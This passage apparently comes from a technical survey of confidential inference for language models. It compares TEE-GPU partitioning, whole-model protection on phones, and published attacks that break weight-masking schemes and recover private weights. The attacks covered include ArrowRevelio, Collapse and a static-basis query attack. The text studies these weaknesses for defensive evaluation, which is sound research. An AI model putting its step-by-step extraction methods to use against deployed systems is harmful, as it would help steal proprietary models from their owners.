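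Fresh masks slow the model down even when there is enough memory. Saini's group measured 70 milliseconds or more per layer for this multiplication, which adds about 2.2 seconds to every token. The delay grows quickly with model size because larger models have both larger matrices and more layers.

Saini and colleagues estimated that the 405-billion-parameter Llama model would take nearly one second per layer and "up to 32 seconds" per token. The per-token figure appears to use the smaller model's 32 layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists 126 layers for the 405-billion-parameter model. At one second per layer, a token would take about 126 seconds, roughly four times the published estimate, which strengthens the argument against fresh masks.

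The table scales the 70-millisecond measurement by the size of V. The last column shows the memory a TEE needs for precomputed masks, assuming the static noise basis with ten secret vectors per layer.

| Model | Layers | Size of V in the TEE | Fresh mask, per layer | Fresh masks, per token | Ten precomputed vectors, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 224 MB | 0.07 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 23 MB |
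| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 896 MB | 0.28 seconds | 22 seconds | 113 MB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 3.25 GB | About 1 second | About 2 minutes | 335 MB |

With precomputed vectors, the TEE doesn't need to load V. For each layer of Llama 3 8B, it stores 0.7 MB and takes 0.23 milliseconds for mixing, both about 300 times less than without precomputation. Saini's group then measured the whole system on a server with SGX and an NVIDIA A100 GPU. For a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with precomputed ones.

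The program used a single thread, so its 187 seconds overstates the delay. If eight cores could share the work perfectly, it would take about 23 seconds. That is still a long wait for an answer to begin, so an owner who wants a usable service has a strong reason to reuse masks. Saini's group broke the scheme by exploiting reused masks.

Memory limits how many vectors the TEE can mix. The group calculated that a 128 MB TEE has room for at most 56 per layer with Llama 3 8B, even if it holds no other data. By the same formula, it has room for only three per layer with the 405-billion-parameter model. A mask design that fits easily in memory for an image network can therefore be slow and short of memory for a large language model.

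#### Could the owner send fresh masks?

Li and colleagues suggest that the model owner could compute the correction for each mask on a remote server and send it to the TEE. For TransLinkGuard on Llama 3 8B, the TEE would need a new mV, which has 4,096 entries, for every layer and every token:

4,096 entries × 4 bytes × 32 layers ≈ 0.5 MB per token

A 500-token answer would use up about 260 MB of secret data, and the prompt would need more. This assumes the TEE generates m itself from a short secret seed shared with the owner. The owner would also have to multiply by V on its own hardware for every token in every layer.

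An image network needs one set of masks per picture, whereas a language model needs a new set for each token. A vehicle or phone would also run out of masks if it lost its connection for long. Sending masks to the device avoids the slow calculation there, but removes much of the reason for running the model on the device.

#### Eighteen tokens per second or 240

With precomputed masks, which are faster but less secure than fresh ones, partitioning reduced Llama 3 8B's speed by more than 90%, from 240 tokens per second to 18. The group also reported a similar figure, 18.6 tokens per second, as the total for eight simultaneous requests. If both figures come from the same test, each request got little more than two tokens per second. Fresh masks reduced the total for eight requests to 0.5 tokens per second.

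Running a model of this size entirely in a processor's TEE may be no slower than partitioning it. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 this way and generated more than five tokens per second for one user. Their processor and software were faster than Saini's, so the comparison doesn't show that partitioning is always slower. But partitioning is meant to make the GPU's speed available, and Saini's system lost most of that speed, far more than a confidential GPU loses.

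Results from image networks can understate this slowdown. On VGG19, TEESlice processed 52 to 71 images per second, depending on the dataset, compared with 84 on an unprotected GPU. An image network needs only one pass per image, while a language model needs another pass for every token it writes. Each pass goes through every layer and requires new masks and new transfers between the TEE and the GPU.

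### Can a phone hold the whole model?

Designers of partitioning schemes for phones usually assume that the secure world has too little memory and no accelerator. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption with four complete language models on a development board with 16 GB of memory. The models, with their sizes at 8 bits per weight, were TinyLlama 1.1B (1.0 GB), Qwen2.5 3B (3.3 GB), Phi-3 3.8B (3.7 GB) and Llama 3 8B (7.9 GB).

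In a simple version, Llama 3 8B took 11.6 seconds to start up, find secure memory and load its weights, then 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt on the main processor. Wang's group found that the board's NPU processed prompts 12.5 times as fast. Their system, TZ-LLM, used the NPU and loaded weights during the computation, which cut the wait for the first token by 77 to 91%, depending on the model and prompt length.

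The average slowdown of 5 to 28% that the group reports for the first token covers tests with prompts of different lengths. Compared with an unprotected model that also loads from storage, the wait was:

- 2.5 to 22.3% longer with 32 tokens
- 22.2 to 55.3% longer with 128 tokens
- 10.2 to 15.2% longer with 512 tokens

Decrypting weights adds little delay when the prompt is short, because the chip can do it while waiting for storage, which takes up most of its time. It also adds little when the prompt is long, because the NPU is busy long enough for decryption to finish in the meantime. With a medium prompt, neither period is long enough to cover all the decryption, so a single average would mislead someone designing an app for medium prompts.

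The wait is much longer when TZ-LLM is compared with an unprotected model that always stays in memory. TZ-LLM was up to 8.5 times slower to produce the first token, though only 13 to 19% slower with 512-token prompts. Most of this difference comes from TZ-LLM giving memory back to other apps between requests, which an unprotected app may also have to do. Keeping the first few layers in secure memory shortens the wait but leaves less memory for everything else.

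#### Whole models in a protected virtual machine

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ASGARD*, used a similar chip but put the model in a virtual machine that had direct use of the NPU. A small, trusted piece of software isolates this virtual machine from the phone's operating system. Unlike Wang's group, they could use the chip maker's NPU software without changing it. They also left the phone's most privileged firmware unchanged.

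MobileNetV1, a small image network, ran 2.01% slower with protection than without it. Moon's group also simulated ShadowNet on the same chip and found it 4.3 times slower than their system. When they removed ShadowNet's disguise and kept only the split, it was still 1.4 times slower. They left out some of the communication time, which favoured ShadowNet because it switches between secure and ordinary hardware more often. For this network, switching back and forth slowed it more than keeping everything protected.

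The group's only language models were the two halves of Lite Transformer, a small model for mobile devices. The half that generates text used about 23 MB of memory, less than 1/300 the size of the 8-bit Llama 3 8B. At first it ran 33.9% slower because the NPU could not perform some operations, so the main processor had to run them, and each handover interrupted the protected virtual machine. Grouping these operations cut the interruptions from 38 to 20 per step and the slowdown to 3.3%. A larger model might need a similar change, but each interruption would take up a smaller share of its longer computing time.

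*ASGARD* shows that an existing phone chip can protect a whole model on its accelerator without splitting it. The virtual machine had 512 MB of memory, so the result does not show that the same approach would work for a multi-gigabyte language model.

#### Arm's newer design

Arm CCA, a newer architecture that runs confidential virtual machines called realms, would remove TrustZone's limits on secure memory. *GuaranTEE* (2024) presents an early test of CCA with a 16 MB MobileNet image classifier. No CCA board was available, so the researchers ran the model on a simulator and counted instructions instead of measuring time.

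*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) reports a total overhead of 17 to 22% for running a model in a realm. The overhead was 16 to 41% for loading the model, 44 to 100% for reading the input and 31 to 133% for writing the output. These figures appear to be based on instruction counts, which may not reflect delays in real memory.

The high overhead of input and output matters little when the whole model is in a realm, because only the prompt and the answer cross the boundary. It would matter much more for a partitioned model, whose data crosses the boundary in every layer. Even with the whole model inside, a realm without access to the phone's accelerator would be slow. Llama 3 8B took 164 seconds on the main processor in Wang's tests, and another 20% would bring the wait to more than three minutes.

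| System | Models tested | Accelerator | Slowdown from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Language models of 1.0 to 7.9 GB | NPU | First token 5–28% on average; later tokens 1–5% |
| ASGARD | Image networks and a small transformer, up to about 55 MB | NPU | 2% for MobileNetV1; 3–6% for the transformer after optimisation |
| Arm CCA | Includes a 16 MB image network | Apparently none | 17–22%, apparently in instructions |

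#### What splitting saves on a phone

Splitting a model does not reduce the total memory it needs. A desktop computer can hold the exposed part in the graphics card's own memory, but a phone's processor and accelerator usually share the same memory, so an 8 GB model takes up about 8 GB of it whether or not the model is split. Wang's group gives 24 GB as the most memory in phones on sale. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight needs 70 GB, so it would not fit even without protection.

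Partitioning reduces how much of that memory has to be secure and leaves the accelerator under the ordinary operating system's control. That makes it easier to add to today's phones, but the model's owner still needs to run a program in the secure world, which phone makers control. If a maker will also provide secure memory and access to the NPU, the measurements favour protecting the whole model. All the phone systems with measured running times assume an attacker who uses only software, so an owner worried about someone opening the device would need stronger hardware.

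## Are the repeated breaks due to poor designs or to the limit on cost?

Masking is one of the few defences left to a model owner when a phone maker will not provide secure memory and access to the accelerator. Between 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that broke masking designs presented as secure. A more careful design could succeed if the designers simply made mistakes, but not if the TEE can do so little computation that every mask it can apply reveals the weights.

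The evidence suggests that both contribute. Designers keep choosing weak masks because of the limit on overhead, but some of the breaks also involved plain errors. Nobody has proved that every low-overhead mask is weak.

### Scaling and shuffling leave directions visible

Wang, Dong and colleagues presented ArrowMatch at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attack compares the directions of columns. In the earlier worked example, the secret columns were (3, 0) and (1, 2), and after scaling and swapping the GPU received (4, 8) and (6, 0). Suppose the public base model has (3.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 2.0) in the same places, because private training changed the weights only a little. The cosine of the angle between two columns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

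| Disguised column | Cosine with public column (3.1, 0.1) | Cosine with public column (0.9, 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) | 0.48 | 0.999 |
| (6, 0) | 0.999 | 0.41 |

The two near-perfect matches reveal the secret order. The attacker then needs only the lengths of the columns, which Wang's group estimated from a small number of the victim's answers. Real columns are easier to match because they have hundreds or thousands of entries. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so the true match is easy to identify.

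Liu and colleagues identify five widely used schemes with this weakness. ArrowCloak hides the directions with only one extra vector product per matrix, so the need to limit computation does not explain this break.

### Reused masks stay in a small space

TransLinkGuard's random masks hide the secret order only if every mask is fresh. Saini and colleagues showed in February 2026 that if the TEE uses a static noise basis instead, an attacker can recover the secret order and the exact weights.

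In Llama 3 8B, the masked activation has 14,336 entries, and a fresh mask can be any vector with that many entries. If the TEE instead makes each mask by linearly combining the same ten stored vectors, all the masks lie in one ten-dimensional subspace. An attacker who has observed enough traffic to find that subspace can ignore it and read the activation's components in the other 14,326 dimensions, which are unmasked.

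Recovering the secrets took 6.2 minutes per layer for Llama 3 8B and about 101 minutes per layer for the 405-billion-parameter model. Attacking one layer after another would take a little over three hours for the smaller model's 32 layers and about nine days for the larger model's 126 layers.

Saini's group ran these tests on a simulation of the protocol with precomputed masks, not on a product. The attack does not work against fresh masks, but few owners would deploy them because they cause a delay of about three minutes before the first token.

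#### A shortcut that nobody needed

The same flaw undermined the integrity checks in Soter and TSQP, which are meant to catch a GPU that returns false results. The TEE hides test inputs among the real ones and compares the GPU's answers with answers it already has. To save work, it makes each test by combining inputs from a small stored set (ten in Soter). All the tests therefore lie in a small subspace, so a dishonest operator can pick them out, answer them correctly and falsify the rest.

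Saini and colleagues regard the static basis as a necessity for hiding the weights of a large language model but only as a "tempting shortcut" for integrity checks. Later work supports this distinction, because Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, describe a cheap check with no stored secret for an attacker to find. It encodes the GPU's result with an error-correcting code, which spreads even a single wrong number over many positions, and then examines a few positions at random. A false result passes one round of the check with probability at most

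(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(F − 1)

where δ is the smallest share of positions that an error can reach, t is the number of positions examined and F is how many values a number can take. If δ were 0.2 and t were 100, the first term would be about two in ten billion. With the 31-bit numbers that *Maverick* uses, the second is about five in ten billion. Repeating the check makes both smaller. The break in the integrity checks was therefore a design error, whereas the break in TransLinkGuard's masks followed from a real shortage of computing power.

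### ArrowCloak's masks share one direction

ArrowCloak changes the direction of each column of weights by adding a secret multiple of a secret vector v. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that using the same v for every column creates a new leak. Each mask changes a column only along v, just as raising the tip of an arrow straight up doesn't move its shadow on the floor directly below. An attacker who works out the direction of v can therefore ignore that dimension and compare the columns in the others. For a column of 768 weights, that leaves 767 dimensions to compare.

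The vector v is easy to find because it runs through the whole matrix. In the three models measured in detail, the group's estimate of v was off by at most 0.032 degrees. The attack, ArrowRevelio, uses only the disguised weights and the public base model, without any queries. It recovered 99.92 to 100% of the hidden order across six combinations of model and task, and took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base.

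The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.59 percentage points of the originals'. Rebuilt image generators were less exact. They drew the right subject but with different accessories and backgrounds.

The language models in these tests, BERT-base and GPT-2, were small. The group's analysis suggests that wider matrices leak more clearly because, under its assumptions, the interference that blurs v is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the matrix width. Going from a width of 768 to the 4,096 of Llama 2 7B would reduce the interference by a factor of about 2.3, but the group did not test this prediction on a model of that size.

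#### Why the hardness argument fails

Wang, Dong and colleagues argued that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving Learning with Errors, because they could write both problems as equations of the same form. Liu and colleagues found three faults in the argument.

- **It runs in the wrong direction.** A proof of hardness has to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak could use the same method to solve Learning with Errors. Wang's group showed only that the equations look alike, and easy problems can have that shape too. If all the errors are zero, for example, ordinary algebra solves the equation.
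- **The rounding does not preserve the equation.** Suppose the scale is 100, a disguised weight is 0.3 and a secret number is 0.5, so that their product is 0.15. As whole numbers, they become 30 and 50, which multiply to 1,500. The other side of the equation becomes 15. Taking remainders does not remove this factor of 100.
- **The parts of the equation depend on one another.** Learning with Errors needs a uniformly random matrix and independent errors. In ArrowCloak, the disguised matrix and the "errors" both come from the same private weights.

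Wang's group checked only whether the errors, taken alone, followed a bell curve of suitable width. When Liu's group repeated the check for the bell shape, BERT passed in all 73 protected layers, but one image classifier passed in only 1 of 48 and two image generators passed in none of 128. Even when models passed, their weights were not protected, because the attack recovered all of BERT's hidden order and 99.91% of the order in an image model that the group had built with artificial bell-shaped errors.

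Chiang, Zingg and colleagues had already pointed out a flaw in the hardness argument in July 2026, in an appendix to their preprint on a scheme called MOSAIC, though they did not try to recover any weights. Wang's group could have avoided this mistake without using more computing power. Without the argument, the only evidence for ArrowCloak's security was that the attacks its designers tried had failed.

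### One attack on all four building blocks

Collapse, which Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, targets the general form (W + S + L)DΠ, which covers every low-overhead combination of the four usual building blocks. Each block leaves some information exposed. Scaling (D) and shuffling (Π) the columns never mixes them. A sparse mask (S) over 1% of the entries leaves the other 99% unchanged. A low-rank mask (L), as in ArrowCloak, affects only a few directions.

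Some designers change their masks regularly so that an attacker cannot gather data about any one mask. Zhou's group used these changes to learn about the masks. If two disguised copies of the same matrix W differ only in their low-rank masks, subtracting one copy from the other cancels W and leaves only the difference between the masks. The full attack first has to undo the different shuffles and scalings, and it uses four disguised copies of each matrix. Keeping the same mask would not help, because ArrowRevelio needs only one disguised copy.

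The group tested BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models, the larger of which has 1.54 billion weights. The table shows average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

| Protection | Building blocks | Surrogate's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | 90.6% |
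| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling, permutation | 90.3% |
| General form | All four | 90.0% |
| None | – | 91.1% |
| Whole model in the TEE (black-box baseline) | – | 62.5% |

The attacker closed 96 to 98% of the gap between the black-box baseline and the unprotected model, and combining all four blocks lowered the surrogate's accuracy by less than a percentage point. The LoRO paper reported a stealing accuracy of 0.94, apparently as a multiple of the baseline, but under Collapse it is 1.45.

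Zhou's group tested only each scheme's disguise for the weights, not the complete system around it. All the tasks were classification, even for the Qwen models, and each figure comes from a single run. The number of tests needed to match the columns grows with the square of the matrix width, so the attack would need at least 28 times as many at width 4,096 as at 768. This makes the attack slower on a large model but does not block it.

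### What it costs to remove a mask

A mask R of fresh random numbers would hide the weights, but computing its correction XR takes the TEE as much computation as computing XW itself, so designers use these weak blocks instead. Zhou and colleagues call the fresh random mask "self-defeating".

The share of a model's work that a TEE can practically do depends on how much slower it is than the GPU. In *SpliTEE* (2026), a GPU ran language models 10 to 27 times as fast as an Intel TDX virtual machine for answers of up to 800 tokens. At these ratios, a TEE that does 4 to 10% of the arithmetic takes as long as the GPU would take to run the whole model. The practical limit is therefore a few percent, and it would rise if CPUs caught up with GPUs.

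Limiting the TEE's computation also limits how many secret numbers a mask can use. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-2 mask has about 16,400 secret numbers to cover 16.8 million weights, or one for every 1,024. An ordinary cipher can stretch a short key into a long stream of random-looking numbers, but that stream has no pattern that would let the TEE compute XR quickly. The mask needs such a pattern, and it must be one that an attacker cannot exploit.

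#### Can the TEE pay in advance?

Masks on activations add less work during inference than masks on weights, because their corrections can be computed beforehand. For a mask R on the weights, the correction XR depends on the activation X, so the TEE can't compute it until X is available.

*SLIP* (2024) presents a splitting scheme that relies on such preparation and calls it provably secure. The secure side keeps the most sensitive part of each matrix and masks the activations it sends out. According to Saini and colleagues, the secure side removes the masks with precomputed corrections. As with TransLinkGuard, each new correction takes a full multiplication somewhere, so only reusing corrections reduces the total computation.

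### An impossibility result or a pattern?

The argument that limited computation causes the breaks has two parts. The first is that a mask must have structure if correcting for it is to take little computation, which follows from the arithmetic. The second is that an attacker can always exploit this structure, which so far has only been observed in the schemes that researchers have examined. The theorem by Zhou and colleagues about the general form covers only the four common blocks, and the same group later proposed two more.

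Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson (2026), in *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication*, prove a real limit for one kind of mask. They use differential privacy, a standard under which changing one entry of the secret matrix should barely change what the server is likely to see. The standard has two parameters. The first, ε, is how much the probabilities may shift, and δ is an allowance for failure, where δ = 1 means no protection at all. For an n-by-n matrix whose entries can take q values, any mask of rank at most r that is chosen independently of the matrix has

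δ ≥ 1 − [(e^ε + q − 1) log₂ q / (q − 1)] × r/n

With q = 2, ε = 1, n = 4,096 and r = 2, δ is at least 0.998. A low-rank mask that needs little enough computation to be useful therefore gives almost no protection by this standard, however the designer chooses it.

The same paper also proves that low-rank masks can hide a secret matrix very well if it is completely random. If the entries are 0 or 1 and the masks have rank 10, a server with unlimited computing power could guess a given entry correctly less than 50.05% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. How well the masks work depends on what the attacker knows beforehand. The masked matrix rules out every candidate that is too far from it, and if only one plausible candidate remains, the attacker has found the secret. A model fine-tuned from a public one is very far from random, because the attacker starts with a close approximation.

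These theorems do not apply directly to ArrowCloak, because Cohen and colleagues assume arithmetic with remainders, masks on both matrices and new masks for every multiplication. They also assume an attacker with unlimited computing power, whereas most practical encryption only has to defeat attackers with limited computing power. Their result rules out perfect secrecy from low-rank masks that take little computation, but attackers with limited computing power might still be unable to remove another mask that takes little computation.

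#### Activations show that a way round can exist

*Maverick* offers such a mask for activations, based on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise. The client picks a vector e with only a few nonzero entries and multiplies it by a public matrix G. The product Ge has no telltale zeros, and cryptographers believe that for suitable matrices nobody can feasibly distinguish it from random numbers. If the client has stored P = MG, where M is the weight matrix, it can find the correction by adding up the few columns of P that correspond to the nonzero entries of e.

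For a matrix 16,384 wide, Merbaum and colleagues found that the client's work, including checking the server's result, took 7.27 milliseconds, while the multiplication itself took 135.12 milliseconds. Fresh-looking masks can therefore be made without a full multiplication for each one, so the limit on computing time did not force designers to use a static noise basis.

*Maverick* needs more memory instead, because P has more columns than the weight matrix. For the feed-forward matrix that TransLinkGuard masks in Llama 3 8B, P would need over 224 MB per layer, or over 7 GB for all 32 layers. *Maverick* is built for public models, where P can be public too. If the weights were private, the owner would also have to keep P secret, because anyone with P and the public G could work out the weights. A phone with 64 MB of secure memory could not hold P.

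Merbaum's group also found that an earlier protocol, which generated fresh masks from reusable public structure, can leak information about the user's input despite being presented as private. Reusing structure is risky outside weight masking too, and a new scheme that does so needs a precise security argument as well as good test results.

### Would higher-rank masks help?

The obvious repair for ArrowCloak is to use many secret directions instead of one, so that an attacker who removes them is left with less of each column. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base with a task with two possible answers. They compared how much arithmetic it takes to remove the mask with how much it takes to run all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

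| Secret directions (rank) | Hidden order recovered | Rebuilt model agrees with the original | TEE's arithmetic, as a share of full TEE execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

At rank 64, the overhead already exceeds the limit of 4 to 10%, and the attacker can still rebuild a model that agrees with the original on more than 95% of inputs. At rank 512, the rebuilt model does no better than guessing, but there is then little point in moving the multiplications out of the TEE.

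A larger model would probably not improve this trade-off. Protection depends on how much of each column the masks cover, and rank 512 covers two thirds of BERT-base's 768 dimensions. Covering the same share of a 4,096-wide matrix would take about 2,700 directions. For a square matrix of any width, removing a mask that covers two thirds of the dimensions takes more arithmetic than the original multiplication. This comparison is based on operation counts, as Liu's group did not measure running times for these masks. It is still the clearest case in which the limit on cost, rather than carelessness, prevents a repair.

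### Mixing rows and columns

Zhou and colleagues propose a different repair. Their extended scheme makes each exposed column a mixture of at least two original columns and also mixes the rows, so an attacker can no longer match one disguised column with one public column. Each mixture has few components, so the TEE can undo it with few operations.

Under Collapse, the average accuracy of surrogates fell to 62.23%, about the same as the black-box baseline, but some individual results were far from their baselines. For the smaller Qwen model on the film-review task SST-2, the surrogate reached 66.94% against a baseline of 51.17%, which is 37% of the way from the baseline to the unprotected model's accuracy. For ViT-Base, the surrogate reached only 53.40% against a baseline of 68.44%, and this offsets cases like Qwen's in the average. Some of the variation may be noise, but the average does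 not guarantee the same protection for a particular model.

The evidence for the extended scheme also has a more basic weakness. Zhou's group attacked it with Collapse, which they had built for the older schemes, and they say that they did not adapt the attack and do not claim universal security. In 2025, ArrowCloak had likewise stopped the attack it was designed to stop, but a year later attacks designed for it broke it. Until someone has seriously tried to undo the row and column mixtures, the result shows little more than that the extended scheme defeats Collapse.

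The scheme is about as slow as its predecessors. In Zhou's prototype, one attention block and one feed-forward block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. Of the 903 milliseconds, the GPU's work took about 5, restoring the results in the TEE took 447, and transfers took 312. The prototype ran in Python and sent its data through sockets, so a better implementation would be faster, but a mask that requires little arithmetic can still leave the GPU idle for almost the entire run.

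### MOSAIC builds on the hard problem itself

MOSAIC, which Chiang, Zingg and colleagues released on July 31, 2026, hides both the user's input and the model's weights from untrusted GPUs. It bases its security on Learning with Errors and Learning Parity with Noise. Cohen and colleagues describe a scheme of this type as low-rank factors with additional noise. In simplified form, such a mask is

R = AB + E

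where A and B are thin matrices and E is a matrix of small random errors. The TEE can remove the effect of AB cheaply, as it does with any low-rank mask. The errors keep the complete mask from being low-rank, so Cohen's limit does not apply to it. They also give the mask the form of a Learning with Errors problem, which looks random to anyone who cannot solve that problem.

MOSAIC adds independent noise, whereas ArrowCloak relied on the changes made by private training. Removing all of the noise would require the TEE to do a full multiplication, so some of it stays in the result. According to Merbaum and colleagues, this gives the protocol a nonzero probability of error. MOSAIC also does not verify the GPUs' results, so tampering by an operator may go unnoticed.

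Merbaum's group compared MOSAIC with *Maverick* on Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 72 billion weights. MOSAIC used one trusted H200 and three untrusted ones. The trusted GPU took 43 milliseconds per token and the untrusted GPUs about 479, so the system would produce about two tokens per second if these times did not overlap. The masked weights occupied about 290 GB, twice the size of ordinary 16-bit weights. *Maverick* generated tokens 10 to 12 times as fast with one untrusted GPU, but it does not hide the weights, and its figure excludes the time needed to prepare masks.

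MOSAIC is the best evidence against the view that cost makes safe weight masking impossible. It applies to a model far larger than those in the tests of ArrowCloak or Collapse, and it rests on problems that cryptographers have studied for years. But its design is only a few months old, and its security depends on whether the chosen sizes and noise levels make those problems hard enough.

MOSAIC currently changes little for phones and office computers, because the trusted part in this test was a data-centre GPU. If a processor's TEE did the same work 10 to 27 times more slowly, as in the *SpliTEE* comparison, the trusted part alone would take roughly half a second to a second per token. An owner with a trusted H200, which has 141 GB of memory, could fit the whole 72-billion-parameter model in it at 8 bits per weight and would not need to mask anything.

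## What changes when a model has no public ancestor?

Researchers broke most of these masks on private models that had started as public ones. Frontier models have no public ancestor, because their developers train them from random numbers and keep every version private. A thief has no public weights to compare with the disguised ones, so some masks that failed on fine-tuned models may work better on frontier models. But the owner also has no part of the model that is already public and therefore safe to leave on the GPU.

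### What each attack takes from the public model

Fine-tuning changes weights so little that each private column still points almost the same way as its public counterpart. Liu and colleagues tested ArrowRevelio, their attack on ArrowCloak, without that resemblance. They disguised a fine-tuned GPT-2 and gave the attack a reference model with the same architecture but independently trained weights. The share of the hidden order it recovered fell from 100% to 0.09%. A random ordering gets one of a matrix's 768 columns right on average, or 0.13%, so the attack did no better than chance. The rebuilt model's accuracy on a task with two possible answers fell from 91.06% to 51.83%.

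This result comes from one small model and one wrong reference, but it should generalise, because nothing makes two training runs that start from different random numbers put similar features in the same columns.

The same experiment shows how a thief could check a suspected ancestor without sending any queries. For each disguised column, the attack measures how much better the best match is than the second best. The average gap was 0.805 with the right reference and 0.009 with the wrong one. The reference doesn't have to be public. A leaked earlier version of a frontier model, or an open model the developer trained from the same checkpoint, could work equally well if its matrices had the same shapes. It is unknown how much further training a model can undergo before the attack stops working. The private training in Liu's BERT test lasted 6,315 steps, and a developer may train for much longer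 between versions.

The four attacks on masks depend on the public model to different degrees:

| Attack | What it uses the public base model for | What else it needs | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch | The order of the columns | Some of the victim's answers | BERT and GPT-2 models |
| ArrowRevelio | The order and scale of the columns, after finding the shared mask direction | Nothing | BERT-base and GPT-2, about 0.1 billion weights each |
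| Collapse | The order and scale of the columns and the entries changed by a sparse mask, after removing low-rank masks | Four disguised copies of each matrix, and a few of the victim's answers | Qwen2.5, 1.54 billion weights |
| Static basis attack | Nothing | Reused masks, and thousands of chosen inputs to the TEE's masking step | Llama 3.1 405B, in simulation |

#### The attack that needs no ancestor

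Saini and colleagues point out that their attack, unlike earlier ones on these protocols, does not require the victim to come from a known public model. The attacker controls the GPU and can choose what the TEE receives. It first sends vectors of zeros, so that the TEE returns only masks, and learns the small space in which all the masks lie. It then sends vectors with a single 1 in a different position each time, filters out the mask and sees where the TEE has moved the 1. Attacking one layer takes 14,346 queries for Llama 3 8B and 53,258 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The rebuilt 8B model ran without the TEE and scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the original.

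Llama 3 is a public model, but the attack doesn't rely on that, so it should work equally well on frontier weights whose owner reuses masks. It requires the attacker to tamper with the protocol, whereas the attackers in the ArrowRevelio and Collapse papers only watch. An owner might try to catch the tampering by checking the GPU's work, but this is difficult with TransLinkGuard because the GPU runs the whole attention step between calls to the TEE, and the checks that need little compute cover only multiplication by a fixed matrix.

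#### What is left of Collapse

The first two of Collapse's three stages do not use the public model. Zhou and colleagues first match the columns of two disguised copies of a matrix. Suppose each copy has its own mask of rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 disguised columns contain 36 independent directions, 32 from the weights and two from each mask. Each original column in the second set that is missing from the first adds one more direction. The attacker can therefore work out the full correspondence by swapping columns and counting the directions. The second stage uses four aligned copies to find the masks and subtract them.

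In three runs on BERT-Base, the first stage matched 100% of the columns and the second recovered masks that were 99.97% similar to the real ones. Since neither stage looks at the public model, both should work on a frontier model too. What remains after them depends on the scheme:

- **LoRO** neither shuffles nor rescales the weights. If the TEE refreshes its masks, as Zhou's group describes, the second stage should return the weights themselves.
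- **Soter** multiplies each exposed matrix by one secret number. Llama 2 7B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers, so a thief would have at most 224 numbers to estimate, plus the layers that Soter keeps in the TEE.
- **ArrowCloak** leaves the thief with unmasked columns in an unknown order and at unknown scales. A mask that never changes is no safer, because ArrowRevelio finds its direction before it consults the public model.
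- **TransLinkGuard** has no additive mask on its weights. The thief has every value from the start, but not the order.

These are inferences from how the attacks work, since neither group reports a complete attack on a model without any ancestor. If the inferences are right, low-rank masks and single scale factors protect a frontier model little better than they protect a fine-tuned one. Shuffling could be stronger when the model has no public ancestor.

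### Does the hidden order matter?

A neural network has no natural order for its hidden units, the numbers that one layer computes and the next one reads. Suppose a layer produces (3, 5) and the next multiplies these by 1 and 10 and adds the results:

3 × 1 + 5 × 10 = 53

If the owner swaps the two units and also swaps the weights that read them, the sum is 5 × 10 + 3 × 1, which is still 53. The usual activation functions treat each unit separately, so they do not change this result. A thief who obtained a whole model reordered in this way would have a copy that works exactly like the original, and no reason to look for the original order.

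To use the model, the thief doesn't need the units' original labels but does need each layer's order to match the next layer's. If the first layer's units are swapped and the next layer's weights are not, the sum is 5 × 1 + 3 × 10 = 35, which is wrong. TransLinkGuard creates this mismatch between adjacent layers, and only the TEE can correct it.

In Llama 3 8B, TransLinkGuard hides two orders per layer, that of the 14,336 feed-forward units and that of the 4,096 numbers passed to the next layer. Storing an order of 14,336 items takes about 22 kilobytes. All the hidden orders in the model would fit in less than one megabyte, compared with 16 GB for the weights. Nobody could guess a secret of that size, but a thief would need only that small amount of information to get a working copy.

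#### Could a thief find the order without an ancestor?

An attacker may be able to recover the column order from the data that passes through the GPU. Some schemes disguise the weights but leave the activations visible. In a plain feed-forward step, the attacker would then see both the output of each disguised column and the next layer's input in its proper order. Each unit's values in the two should rise and fall together, so a few thousand tokens might be enough to match every column to its proper position. None of these papers reports trying this on a language model. The attack would not work if the TEE masked the activations with fresh random numbers, but that is slow for the reasons given earlier.

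A thief could also try to learn the missing connections by training. TransLinkGuard simulated a similar attack on Llama 2 7B, and the copy performed far worse than the original, but the simulated attacker had only about 1% of the training data. A thief might also be able to match the weights entering a unit with those leaving it if the two share some pattern, such as their typical size. It is not yet known whether such patterns are strong enough in large models.

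Unknown scales are a lesser obstacle. With the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change the model's output. This is not exactly true of the smoother functions in most recent language models, so the thief has to estimate the scales. With one scale per column, Llama 2 7B would have about 1.4 million of them, compared with nearly 7 billion weights. Once the thief knows the order, fitting the scales to the model's answers is ordinary fine-tuning.

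### A secret backbone cannot stay outside the TEE

TEESlice, the design by Li and colleagues, works because its backbone is public and only the small private additions need the TEE. The developer of a frontier model has trained every weight privately, so the private part was never small.

TEESlice protects Δ, the difference between the private and public weights. When a model has no public ancestor, Δ is effectively the whole weight matrix, so the TEE would have to do all the computation.

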